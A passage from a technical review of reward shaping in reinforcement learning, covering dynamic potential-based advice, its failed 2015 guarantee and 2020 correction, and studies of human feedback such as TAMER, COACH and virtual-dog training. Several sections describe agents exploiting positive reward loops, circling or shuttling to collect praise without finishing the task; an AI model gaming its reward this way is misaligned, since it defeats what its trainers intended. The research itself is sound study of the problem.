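Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ₀(s,a)

Here Φ₀ is the potential before any learning. To recover the best policy for the original task, an agent would have to choose the action with the highest Q′(s,a) + Φ₀(s,a). If Φ₀ = 0 everywhere, the agent can pick the action with the highest shaped value, Q′(s,a). On this account, DPBA would be as easy to use as a state potential and would accept any advice.

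In 2020 Behboudian and colleagues, with Harutyunyan among the coauthors, showed that the claimed guarantee does not hold. DPBA can change which policy is best unless the agent adds back the current potential rather than the initial one. Although the guarantee motivated the 2015 experiments, they are still informative about how quickly agents learn with DPBA.

### A grid that rewards going in circles

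The first test was a small version of the bicycle problem. It used the 20-by-20 grid already described, with advice worth 1 for any move right or down. The agent started in the corner opposite the goal and earned a reward only for reaching it. An episode ended after 10,000 steps if the agent had not reached the goal. Harutyunyan and colleagues compared three agents: one with no advice, one with the advice added directly to its reward, and one that used DPBA. Each was trained with Sarsa and γ = 0.99 over 50 runs of 100 episodes.

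The agent with advice added directly to its reward took longer and longer to reach the goal as training went on, because it had found a positive reward cycle. A direct route takes 38 moves, all of them right or down, and earns a discounted total of about 32 in advice. An agent that alternates between right and left forever earns 1 on every second move, for a discounted total of about 50. The goal reward would have to be much larger than 1 to make up the difference, especially since it arrives 38 moves away.

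The DPBA agent received the same advice and learned significantly faster than the agent without advice. Behboudian and colleagues later repeated this comparison with a reward of 1 at the goal and again found a clear speed-up.

Harutyunyan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a simpler method, a fixed state potential equal to the sum of the agent's two coordinates, does better at the beginning because the program doesn't have to learn it. They left it out of the comparison because it relies on knowing which cells are closer to the goal, while the advice was only about which moves to make. In this grid, a designer who knows one will usually know the other. The case for DPBA is stronger in tasks where a person can recognise a good action but can't assign a value to a state.

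### Five ways to balance a pole

Cart-pole is closer to that situation. In the 2015 version, the agent received a penalty if the pole tilted more than 45 degrees and 0 otherwise. An episode ended when the pole fell or after 10,000 steps. The advice gave 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning, which is roughly how a person balances a broom on one hand.

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared five Sarsa(λ) agents over 50 runs of 100 episodes. Three used the leaning advice in different ways. One of these used the advice itself as the potential, Φ = R_h, which the paper calls myopic because it ignores future advice. (Knox and Stone's state potential built from Ĥ was myopic in the same sense.) A fourth agent used a fixed state potential that fell with the square of the pole's angle, which requires exact measurements that an outside observer may not have.

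They found the best discount factor, γ, varied widely between methods, so they reported each method at its own best γ and at 0.8, the best value for the agent without advice. The scores are average steps per episode, given first for the last ten episodes and then for the whole run.

| Method | Best γ | Last ten, best γ | Whole run, best γ | Last ten, γ = 0.8 | Whole run, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
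| No advice | 0.8 | 5,115 | 3,122 | 5,115 | 3,122 |
| Advice added to reward | 0.99 | 9,511 | 6,821 | 6,357 | 3,405 |
| Myopic potential, Φ = R_h | 0.99 | 8,618 | 3,963 | 80 | 66 |
| Potential from the pole's angle | 0.99 | 9,860 | 8,292 | 3,745 | 2,118 |
| DPBA | 0.4 | 9,982 | 9,181 | 8,662 | 5,228 |

DPBA scored highest in every column. With its best γ, it balanced the pole reliably after about 30 episodes. The 10,000-step ceiling then left little room for differences in final performance, so DPBA's lead over the angle potential shows mainly in the average over the whole run.

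The myopic potential performed badly at γ = 0.8, where the pole stayed up for only 80 steps. The paper reports this sensitivity to γ but does not explain it. The sign reversal is a likely reason, if the agent chose its actions without adding the potential back. Every recommended push then loses 0.1 in value compared with the other push. If the penalty for a fall is 1, then at γ = 0.8 a fall more than ten steps away has a weight below 0.1, so the agent has little reason to avoid it and tends to push the wrong way until the pole is nearly down. At γ = 0.99, the weight doesn't drop that low until a fall is about 230 steps away, so the same 0.1 does much less harm. DPBA used the same advice and the same γ without this drop in performance.

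Adding the advice directly to the reward worked far better in cart-pole than on the grid. A positive reward cycle here means rocking the cart back and forth under the pole, which is a good solution because the task is to keep the episode going. The added reward still distorts the task in one respect, because an agent that solves it by holding the pole exactly upright earns no advice reward when the pole isn't leaning.

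The comparison at a fixed γ of 0.8 is uneven because the three other shaping methods all did best at 0.99. At 0.8, the angle potential did worse than no shaping. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not report a comparison with every method at 0.99, so the fixed-γ results don't show how DPBA would compare there.

Harutyunyan and colleagues give two reasons why DPBA works best with γ set to 0.4. A small γ makes the potential converge faster, and the agent no longer has to look far ahead when every step brings useful shaping reward. But at 0.4, a penalty ten steps away has a weight of about 0.0001. The agent can barely detect a fall until just before it happens, so most of what it learns must come from the advice. The rule about leaning is good enough that an agent that did little more than follow it would balance the pole well. TAMER goes further and sets the discount factor on human approval to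 0.

Behboudian and colleagues also reproduced the speed-up on cart-pole, with γ = 1. They used a different version of the task, with episodes of at most 200 steps and a reward of 1 per step, so the scores are not comparable. Their result still suggests that DPBA's advantage over an agent without advice does not depend on a very small discount factor.

### Mario with a trainer at the keyboard

In both experiments, a formula supplied the advice for every state and action, and nobody watched the agent. The paper left direct advice from people for future work, warning that people are inconsistent and that convergence is harder to analyse when the same action receives different advice at different times. In a demonstration from the same year, *Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) asked people to train an agent in Infinite Mario Bros., a public remake of the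 Nintendo game.

The agent chose among 12 combinations of controller buttons, 25 times a second. Its environment reward was the game's points, which it gained for things like killing enemies and collecting coins and lost for getting hurt or dying. It estimated each action's value from 7,072 features of the situation, making nearly 85,000 features across all 12 actions. It started out playing almost at random.

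The trainers watched five episodes at full speed and pressed a key whenever they thought Mario had done something good. Mario then played another 95 episodes without them. The "experts" knew how the program represented the game; the "non-experts" did not, and a few had never come across Mario. Each condition had 21 runs.

| Training | Points in the first five episodes | Cumulative points |
|---|---|---|
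| No advice | −376 | 470 |
| Non-experts | 401 | 677 |
| Experts | 402 | 774 |

The trainers pressed the key on about 1.5% of the steps, or roughly 45 times per run, which at 25 steps a second means about two minutes of watching. The improvement was large for so little effort, and most of the visible effect came immediately, while the trainers were still pressing. The experts' cumulative score was 97 points higher than the non-experts', but the standard errors were 47 and 60, and Harutyunyan and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups. They take this as a sign that the method tolerates advice of varying quality, but it could equally mean that knowing the program's features doesn't help anyone recognise a good jump.

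Trainers could only approve. A press gave the advice a positive value and silence gave it 0, because the paper treats the absence of approval as punishment. It takes this idea from research on how people train. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, had classified 227 people who trained an animated dog to chase rats away from a field. Of these, 125 usually rewarded correct actions and didn't respond to incorrect ones, so their silence did mean disapproval. Another 93 usually responded to both, 6 mainly punished, and 3 rarely responded.

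This evidence doesn't transfer easily to Mario. The rats came one at a time, every two seconds, and Loftin and colleagues counted a trainer as focused on reward only if they praised more than half of the dog's correct actions. Mario takes 25 actions a second, too many for anyone to judge. When a trainer presses the key on 1.5% of the steps, silence on the other 98.5% mostly means they had no time to respond, and many of those actions must have been good. Recording silence as 0 rather than as a negative number does less harm, because the program then only fails to praise these actions. But as with approval added to reward, silence would gradually erase the advice if the potential kept learning after the trainer left. The two-page paper doesn't specify whether it did.

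The trainers' reaction time also makes it hard to tell which action a press refers to. Knox and Stone assumed that a press refers to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, which at Mario's speed would be 5 to 15 actions ago. The Mario agent didn't try to identify that action. It credited the press to the current action, relied on eligibility traces (the record of recent steps that Sarsa(λ) uses to spread each update backwards), and treated any remaining error as noise. Traces give the most credit to the latest action and less to earlier ones, although the trainer was probably reacting to an earlier one. The agent still improved. Mario often holds the same buttons for many steps in a row, so the action at the moment of the press may well have been the same as the one the trainer liked.

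The demonstration compared DPBA only with an agent that received no advice. The scores therefore show that the 45 key presses helped, but not that learning a potential from them was better than adding them to the reward or using them to bias the choice of action. DPBA did do better than directly added advice on the grid and in cart-pole, but the advice there was complete, consistent and instantaneous.

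### Advice that was never wrong on purpose

All three experiments measured how quickly an agent improved with advice that was meant to help and mostly did. On the grid, every move on the shortest routes was a recommended one. Pushing towards the lean is a sensible way to balance a pole, and the Mario trainers were trying to praise good play. None of the experiments gave the agent harmful advice to see whether it would recover.

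Faster learning from good advice is weak evidence for policy invariance, because an agent that always follows good advice also ends up behaving well. The Mario paper states that advice of any quality should do an agent no lasting harm, an aim that only bad advice could have tested. The grid experiment came closest to such a test, because even good advice trapped an agent that received it as plain reward. DPBA's agent avoided the trap for 100 episodes, but the advice never conflicted with the shortest route. Behboudian and colleagues say the error in the proof went unnoticed because of this gap in the 2015 tests.

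## Whether people reward loops, and what their feedback means, 2012 to 2019

Programmers wrote the reward rules that led the bicycle to circle and the grid agent to shuttle back and forth. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone predicted that ordinary trainers would unknowingly create the same kind of loop through their feedback. They called the problem positive circuits, another name for positive reward cycles.

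The prediction rested on how much people praise. Sophie's trainers had favoured praise even when the robot was doing badly, and Knox and Stone found the same tendency in their own records. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the mountain car, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. The eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game also gave more praise than criticism.

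With a discount factor (γ) of 1, an agent that forever repeats a circuit with a net gain earns an infinite return, while reaching the goal earns a finite return, however large the goal reward. A discount factor slightly below 1 helps little. If γ is 0.99 and feedback around a circuit averages 0.5 per step, circling forever earns a return of about 50.

Earlier designers had mostly avoided the problem by using a low γ, apparently without identifying it. Programs that learn from a prewritten reward rarely use a γ below 0.9, but Cobot used 0.7, Sophie 0.75 and TAMER 0. A project on training a prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its program took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

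### Raising the discount factor

Knox and Stone tested the idea on the 19 models of approval from their mountain-car study. They used each model as the only reward for a version of Sarsa(λ) and varied γ from 0 to 1. They let each agent practice for 3,500 episodes, then measured its performance over the next 500. With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score, meaning the car never reached the top within the 400 steps allowed. With γ at 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet the failing agents collected more predicted approval per episode than the successful ones, with small exceptions for three models. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing cars, and each was repeating a circuit.

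These people had trained agents with γ at 0, and they might have given different feedback to an agent that planned ahead. A second experiment therefore split 42 trainers, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks, among five discount factors, with 7 to 10 at each. They guided a simulated robot through a maze of 30 cells, in which the shortest route took 19 moves. The robot replanned about 40 times per move from its current model of the trainer's approval, so it acted almost optimally under that model. Training stopped when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

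Success fell steadily as γ rose. Despite the small groups, the difference was clear between γ values of 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006) and between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03), but not between 0 and 0.7. Trainers adapted to some extent. Everyone in the γ = 0 group gave more reward than punishment, while most people in the two groups with the highest γ gave more punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group said that only the punishment key seemed to work.

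Adapting was rarely enough to eliminate circuits with a net gain. Knox and Stone searched all 42 finished models and found at least one such circuit in 35. Even among trainers who mostly punished, half left at least one. The trainers whose models had none all gave less than 0.63 units of reward for each unit of punishment.

### When reaching the goal does not end the reward

A positive circuit is attractive to the agent partly because reaching the goal ends the episode, and with it all further praise. Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tried to remove this disadvantage by sending the agent from the goal straight back to the start, so that reward could continue without a break.

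The three-state corridor shows why this can work. Suppose the only rewards are the trainer's presses, worth 1 for each forward move, and γ is 0.95. From state 2, finishing earns 1, while stepping back and forth forever earns a discounted total of 9.74. If the goal leads back to state 0, an agent that always moves forward earns a press on every move, for a discounted total of 1/0.05 = 20. The same feedback from the trainer now makes going forward the better policy.

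In the maze, with 107 trainers after exclusions, the change removed most of the effect of the discount factor. Agents with γ at 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did about equally well, and those with γ at 1 did somewhat worse. The agents with γ at 0.99 had also learned more than a single route to the goal. Knox and Stone took the agents that had reached the goal five times and started them from each of ten cells off the best path. In the 0.99 group, 18 of 19 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one agent at 0.9, one at 1 and none at lower settings. The groups may have visited different cells during training, so foresight may not account for the whole difference.

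The remedy depends on how well the agent can plan. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, had already found that an agent tends to stay among places it has visited if it mostly updates its estimates for places near where it is, as Sarsa and Q-learning do. All estimates start at 0 and most feedback is positive, so visited places have higher estimates than unvisited ones. In the maze, agents that updated locally took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for agents that updated every cell.

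It also depends on the trainer's feedback favouring forward moves. If the trainer praised every move in the corridor, forward or back, shuttling would also be worth 20, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the goal.

### A dog, a path and a garden

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues looked directly for loops in people's feedback, using a task small enough to measure every response. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and must reach its house in the top right. The correct route follows a path up the left side and along the top (up, up, right, right). The other four tiles are garden, which the dog must stay out of.

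The grid allows 24 different moves. Thirty-nine people each saw every move once, in random order, with a different dog making each one. They responded to each move on a sliding scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

The researchers were interested in one loop: up, up, right, down, down, left. The first three moves follow the path, the next two go through the garden, and the last returns the dog to the start. A teacher who gives +0.5 for each correct move and −0.5 for each wrong one rewards the three moves along the path and the one that leaves the garden, and punishes the two through the garden, for a total of +1. The participants' responses to the six moves totaled +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants.

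In 2019, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, gave a fuller analysis that considered whether people might think a dog minds scolding more than it enjoys praise, in which case a positive sum on the scale would not tempt it. Asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises or nothing at all, 35 of the 39 people chose the scoldings and praises. The researchers then counted the people whose feedback contained at least one of several possible loops that, by their own account, the dog would like. This different measure also gave 36 of 39.

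Of the 39 participants, 17 judged the direction of each move, 17 judged the tile the dog stepped onto, and 5 fitted neither pattern. The first group praised steps in the right direction and punished steps in the wrong one, including steps back along the path. The second group praised any step onto the path, even away from the house, and punished any step into the garden, so the dog could earn praise on every move by walking up and down the path. Most of the second group had understood the task, since 12 of the 17 had mentioned going to the house when they described it beforehand. Only one of the 39 participants gave feedback suited to a dog that maximises reward.

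The labels on the scale made little difference. In a repeat with 80 people, half used a scale labelled only with physical responses, such as a shock, a tap or a rub, and half used one labelled only with scolding and praise. Feedback contained a loop for 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

### Praise that fades

A real teacher works with one learner and might stop praising the early steps once the learner has mastered them. Ho, Littman and colleagues tested this with 37 people who each trained a single dog for eight "game days". The participants didn't know that the dog's moves were scripted. It wandered at first, improved, walked the route perfectly on days 6 and 7, and went round the six-step loop on day 8.

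Praise for correct moves declined as the dog improved, and the loop earned less than before. But its average total was still +0.67, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total. On that last day, correct moves before the final one still earned about 0.65, more than the value of plain praise.

In the 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues extended the run of perfect days from two to seven, with 41 new participants. Responses to the same correct moves fell to about 0.43, and the loop's total fell to +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. Fading praise can therefore remove much of the gain from this loop. The experiment did not measure shorter loops along the path, where a dog would receive less punishment. The praise also faded because the script made the dog behave perfectly for a week, whereas a dog that maximised reward would have found the loop long before then.

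### Teaching a learner that exploits the loop

Once a dog starts circling for praise, its teacher can see that something is wrong. To find out whether people then change their feedback, Ho and colleagues replaced the script with live learning algorithms. They ran three experiments, each with 180 people split equally among six algorithms. Two algorithms treated feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. The other four treated it as reward to maximise. These four learned either by trial and error or by planning with a map of the grid, and started with either neutral or optimistic estimates. Each person had ten game days of up to ten steps, and the researchers told them that a bonus depended on how well the learner did afterwards.

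In simulations, all six algorithms learned the task from a teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and punished steps in the garden and backward steps. Human teachers got all six to stay on the path, but they reliably taught the complete task only to the two that treated feedback as evidence. The reward-maximising algorithms walked the path and received praise without entering the house.

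Ho and colleagues found no evidence that people removed the loops. In the first experiment, the learners sometimes moved at random, and teachers gave the same average praise for early correct moves whether or not the learner was exploiting the praise. Learners that planned, and so exploited praise most efficiently, received slightly more of it than those that learned by trial and error. The second experiment left out the random moves, which could have hidden the exploitation from the teacher. People teaching reward maximisers then gave slightly more praise for moves close to the house. In the third experiment, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet, and feedback again did not differ between the algorithms.

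Ten short days may be too few for people to see what has gone wrong, and some of the maze trainers in Knox and Stone's study did switch to punishment. The dog's only reward also came from its teacher. In a task with an environment reward, a loop does damage only if it yields more reward than the task itself, and mountain car's penalty of −1 per step was enough to remove the advantage of looping under action biasing. Still, a designer who adds feedback to reward relies on trainers to notice and fix loops, and 540 people gave little sign of doing so.

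### Feedback as a message

If people don't intend praise as a reward to be maximized, feedback that adds up to a positive total around a loop of actions is not a teaching error. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that human rewards and punishments work best as information about the value of an action. In their example, a mentor praises a student's short, clear sentences. A student who wrote that way only to earn praise should stop once the mentor no longer reads his work, but one who took the praise as information would continue.

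They add that a trainer who rewards progress must also punish every step backward by enough to cancel the reward, but a trainer whose praise means "this is the right way" has no reward to cancel.

The simplest version of this idea treats feedback as a label, right or wrong. Griffith and colleagues' policy shaping of 2013, the source of the Advise algorithm, works this way. The two successful algorithms in the dog experiments rest on the same principle but also use the strength of the response. They assume that a response f, on the scale from −1 to 1, has a likelihood of

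1 / (1 + e^(−2f))

if the action was correct, and 1 / (1 + e^(2f)) if it was not. For praise of 0.5 these come to 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose the dog is on a tile with two possible moves and considers them equally likely to be correct. One praise raises the probability of the praised move to 0.73 and a second raises it to 0.88. This matches Griffith's formula for a trainer who is right 73% of the time. If the teacher does nothing, f is 0, the two likelihoods are equal and the dog's beliefs stay the same.

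No loop can form because the learner, like a TAMER agent, never adds up feedback from different tiles. The method works less well with feedback from the people who judged tiles. They labelled steps in both directions along the path as correct, so the learner can infer that it should keep out of the garden but not which way to walk.

### The same step, praised and then criticised

Both label methods assume that the right feedback for an action doesn't depend on how the learner has been behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. People trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told them their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked straight over the green tiles, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good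 dogs took the shortest safe route.

Each dog behaved according to its description for two episodes. In the third, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the responses to the detour's first step, which was the same action in the same place for everyone. The responses were on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
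| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to approve of the step when it was an improvement and disapprove otherwise. Neither a fixed table R_h(s,a) nor a fixed human reinforcement model Ĥ can represent both responses. Averaging the responses would make it look as if people had no strong opinion about the step.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage of an action, which measures how much better the action is than the learner's current behaviour:

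A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here V(s), the value of the state under the current policy, is the average of the state's action values, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. On this account, praise fades because the learner has improved. Once the learner always takes the best action, V(s) equals that action's value, so the advantage is zero. Trainer fatigue would also make praise fade, but it would not turn approval of the same step into disapproval.

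The table compares the advantages in the corridor, with a goal reward of 5 and γ = 0.95, for an agent that tosses a coin at every step and one that always goes forward.

| Move | Advantage, coin-tossing agent | Advantage, agent that always goes forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 0.86 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | −0.86 | −0.49 |
| 1 to 0 | −0.48 | −0.46 |
| Back from 0 | −0.16 | −0.23 |

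A trainer who gave these numbers would praise the beginner for each step forward, most of all near the goal, and later respond only to mistakes.

### Learning from advantages

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"). In a standard actor-critic algorithm, one component, the actor, stores a policy and another, the critic, estimates V. After each move, the critic computes the temporal-difference error, and the actor makes the action more likely if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer's feedback.

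The substitution works because the temporal-difference error is an estimate of the advantage. The Bellman equation for the current policy is

Q(s,a) = E[R + γV(s′)]

Subtracting V(s), which is a fixed number once the state is known, gives

E[R + γV(s′) − V(s)] = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a)

The last two terms inside the brackets are a potential-based shaping reward with V as the potential. A trainer who gives advantages is therefore giving, on average, the sum of the environment reward and a shaping reward, R + F. DPBA instead treats advice as F alone, and a programmer who stores approval directly as a potential assumes that the trainer is giving Φ.

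MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a locally best policy even without exact advantages, if the expected feedback equals Q(s,a) − v(s), where v can be any function of the state alone. Shaping with a state potential has an effect of the same form, since it changes Q(s,a) to Q(s,a) − Φ(s). In both cases, the subtracted term is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't change how the actions compare.

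One of the researchers used COACH to train a wheeled robot that had a camera and chose an action every 33 milliseconds. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, in less than two minutes each. A TAMER version learned three of them. Approval sometimes made it unlearn an action. After many rapid presses for staying still, a single later press was a lower target and pulled down the predicted feedback for staying still, until the prediction for moving forward was higher. In COACH, any positive press makes the action more likely. The comparison is weak evidence of how a novice would do, because it involved one trainer, who knew the algorithm and deliberately used the kinds of feedback it was built for.

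### Where the advantage reading falls short

The experiments fit the advantage reading only loosely. A dog that has been taking the detour and takes it again is following its policy, so the advantage of its first step is zero, but people gave that step −18.3. Under that reading, people also should have disapproved most when a good dog got worse, but the good dog's average was −10.8, and the difference between the two groups was not significant. Perhaps people were criticising the alright dog for failing to improve after two rounds of feedback. In the scripted garden task, the advantage of a correct move should have been zero throughout the perfect days, but people were still giving 0.43 after seven of them.

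The loops are harder to explain. Under a fixed policy, the advantages around a loop with no environment reward are pure shaping terms, and by the telescoping sum they cannot add up to more than zero unless some state values are negative. The six-step loop in the garden ought to have earned the dog zero or less, but it earned +1.20. If people's feedback is an advantage, they must be adding at least 0.2 per move on average, which would agree with the general bias towards praise.

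COACH can absorb such a surplus into v(s) if it is the same for every action in a state, but an agent that maximises feedback collects it again on every move. In the corridor, suppose a trainer's feedback equals the coin-tossing agent's advantages plus a constant b. From state 2, wandering forever is worth 20b − 4.14 and finishing is worth 0.86 + b, so an agent that maximises feedback stops finishing once b exceeds about 0.26.

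### What a potential does to feedback of this kind

If trainers gave exact advantages for one fixed policy, though the evidence suggests they don't, a program could add them to the environment reward without conversion. The total would be R + R + F, which has the same best policies as R because doubling a reward doesn't change which behaviour earns most. The danger in real feedback comes from the surplus and from feedback that follows other patterns, and a valid potential removes the incentive to loop in both cases.

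Potential-based shaping removes the loop but doesn't recover what the trainer meant. Suppose a trainer judges individual tiles, and a program records path tiles as Φ = 1, garden tiles as −1 and the house as 0. With γ at 1, a step along the path earns 0 in either direction, a step from the path into the garden earns −2, and a step back out earns 2. Walking up and down the path no longer earns any reward. But the last step into the house earns −1, and steps along the path earn nothing for bringing the dog closer to the house, although most of these trainers had said they wanted it to go there.

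A trainer who judges whether the agent is improving causes a different error. If a program stores the trainer's first approval of the detour as a potential for that action, it will keep steering the agent towards the detour after the trainer has come to regard it as a mistake. With a correct implementation of look-ahead advice, this potential amounts to a poor starting value, which the environment reward R can eventually correct. The trainer's later disapproval does not contribute to that correction unless the potential can change during learning.

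The garden task has no R. Shaping rewards from a potential add the same total, −Φ(s₀), to every course of action, so if a program turned all of the teacher's feedback into such rewards, every policy would be equally good. The dog would have no reason to go into the house rather than circle through the garden.

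## The failed guarantee and its replacements, 2020 to 2023

Dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), a 2015 method that learns a potential from advice, was supposed to guarantee that no advice could change which policy is best. In 2020 Behboudian and colleagues showed that this guarantee was false. The 2015 proof kept the wrong potential in its telescoping sum.

### The potential that remains

Harutyunyan and colleagues had summed the shaping rewards from the start of learning. Everything cancels except the first potential, Φ₀, so they concluded that Q′ = Q − Φ₀. This is correct for the first state and action of the agent's life. But the agent makes a new choice at every step, and its choice at step t should depend only on the rewards from step t onwards. The shaping part of those rewards is

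[γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ,aₜ)] + γ[γΦₜ₊₂(sₜ₊₂,aₜ₊₂) − Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁)] + …

The terms cancel as before, but now the one that remains is the potential at step t:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φₜ(s,a)

The agent must therefore maximise Q′(s,a) + Φₜ(s,a) to find the best action for the original task. Setting every potential to zero at the start removes Φ₀ from the formula but not Φₜ, and DPBA works by moving Φₜ away from zero.

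Devlin and Kudenko's proof for changing potentials over states doesn't have this problem, because the value left over is the same for every action in a state. When the potential also depends on the action, that value can differ between actions, and the agent has to correct for it.

| Potential | Offset in the shaped value | Same for all actions? | What the agent must add back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, states only | −Φ(s) | Yes | Nothing |
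| Changing, states only | −Φₜ(s) | Yes | Nothing |
| Fixed, states and actions | −Φ(s,a) | No | Φ(s,a) |
| Changing, states and actions | −Φₜ(s,a) | No | Φₜ(s,a) |

### Advice as ordinary reward after all

DPBA trains Φ until it equals minus the value of the advice. Write H(s,a) for that value, the discounted total of advice the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Once Φ has converged to −H, the shaped value is

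Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + H(s,a)

This is the action value for the reward R + R_h. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q′ therefore maximises the sum of environment reward and advice reward, as if the programmer had added the advice directly to the reward.

In the three-state corridor, with a goal reward of 5, γ = 0.95 and approval of 1 for every forward move, this brings back the loop. Suppose the agent is already shuttling between states 1 and 2, and Φ has converged for that behaviour. Its values in state 2 are:

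| Move from state 2 | Q | Φ | Q′ = Q − Φ | Q′ + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward to the goal | 5 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Back to state 1 | 0 | −9.74 | 9.74 | 0 |

The agent keeps shuttling back and forth if it chooses actions by Q′ alone, but it goes to the goal if the current potential is added back. Using Q′ alone would also mislead an agent that already walks straight to the goal. Once Φ has converged for that policy, Q′ from state 2 is 6 for going forward and about 6.36 for stepping back once before finishing, so the agent starts to step back.

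The 2015 grid experiment seems to contradict this, because the DPBA agent avoided the loop that trapped the agent with plain advice. Neither the 2015 paper nor the 2020 one explains why. The most likely explanation is that learning slowed down before the loop became worthwhile, but this is inferred from the update rules and has not been tested.

Suppose a DPBA agent starts with all potentials at zero and a learning rate of 0.1 for Φ. Its first loop, a move right and back left, earns a total of about −0.1 because Φ falls between the agent's departure and its return. The loop earns the full 1 specified by the advice only when Φ has fallen to about −50, which takes many repetitions. An agent with plain advice earns that 1 on its first loop. In the 2015 settings, the learning rate for Q dropped from 0.05 to about 0.0003 within 5,000 updates, so the DPBA agent's value estimates may have almost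 stopped changing while its potential was still far from converged.

### Advice that points away from the goal

Behboudian and colleagues then tested deliberately wrong advice, which the 2015 experiments had not done. They used a four-cell grid in which the shortest route to the goal was right, up, then left. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, while every other move earned 0. Moving into a wall left the agent where it was. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps. The simulated adviser gave 1 for moves that led away from the goal.

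The agents learned by Sarsa with γ = 0.3, so distant rewards counted for almost nothing. Finishing from the cell next to the goal earns 1. If each step back along the route earns 1 in advice, two such steps are worth 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so an agent that maximises the sum of the task and advice rewards does better by stepping back than by finishing.

Over 50 runs, the DPBA agent did not converge to the shortest route, while the agent without advice did. To check whether the DPBA agent had stopped exploring too early, Behboudian and colleagues raised its initial rate of random moves from 0.1 to 0.3 and then to 0.5, but it still failed. They had also tried four learning rates for Q and four for Φ and kept the best combination, so poor settings are an unlikely cause.

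The counterexample has only four cells, but it is enough to refute the 2015 claim, which covered all advice in all tasks. Bahrpeyma therefore lists DPBA in the lowest of the survey's five classes of guarantee, alongside methods that never had a guarantee.

### Why the corrected method learned slowly

The correction keeps DPBA's shaping rewards but has the agent choose the action with the highest Q′(s,a) + Φₜ(s,a). This cancels the offset, so the agent ranks its actions by their value in the original task. In the four-cell grid, the corrected agent found the shortest route despite the bad advice.

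Behboudian and colleagues then reversed the advice, so that it rewarded every move towards the goal. They expected the corrected agent to learn faster than an agent without advice. It learned more slowly, although it eventually found the shortest route.

They trace the delay to a mismatch between old and new potentials. The agent's estimate of Q′ comes from past shaping rewards, which the program computed from the potentials of that time. When the agent chooses an action, it adds today's potential. Because the advice is positive, the potentials of recommended actions keep falling, so the agent adds a more negative number than its estimate can offset. The recommended actions therefore look worse than they are. In the journal version of the work, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021), in *Policy invariant explicit shaping*, give the potentials of the three correct moves during one such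 experiment:

| Correct move | Episode 10 | Episode 20 | Episode 30 | Episode 40 | Episode 50 | Episode 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, from the first cell | −0.09 | −0.37 | −0.56 | −0.79 | −0.92 | −0.97 |
| Up, from the second cell | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.65 | −0.95 | −1.14 | −1.22 |
| Left, into the goal | −0.29 | −0.84 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Between episodes 10 and 20, the potential for moving up from the second cell falls by 0.30. The goal reward is worth 0.3 from that cell, so if the agent's estimate still reflected the potential at episode 10, the mismatch would cancel the reward's entire value. The potentials begin to settle around episode 50, which is also when the corrected agent starts to find the best route.

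Waiting for Φ to settle before training the agent would probably not have helped. Look-ahead advice with a fixed potential is equivalent to using that potential as the starting values. For an agent that takes the shortest route, the converged potentials in the second cell are −1.3 for going up and about −0.42 for going back left. An agent with these starting values would at first prefer the wrong move and have to unlearn that preference from the environment reward. The minus sign that makes DPBA's shaping reward match the advice also reverses the advice when the agent adds the potential back.

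The corrected method also brought no benefit in the larger tasks from the 2015 paper, the 20-by-20 grid and cart-pole. So neither version of DPBA meets all three requirements Behboudian and colleagues set for a shaping method. Both accept arbitrary advice, but the original can change the best policy and the corrected one doesn't speed up learning.

### Policy invariant explicit shaping

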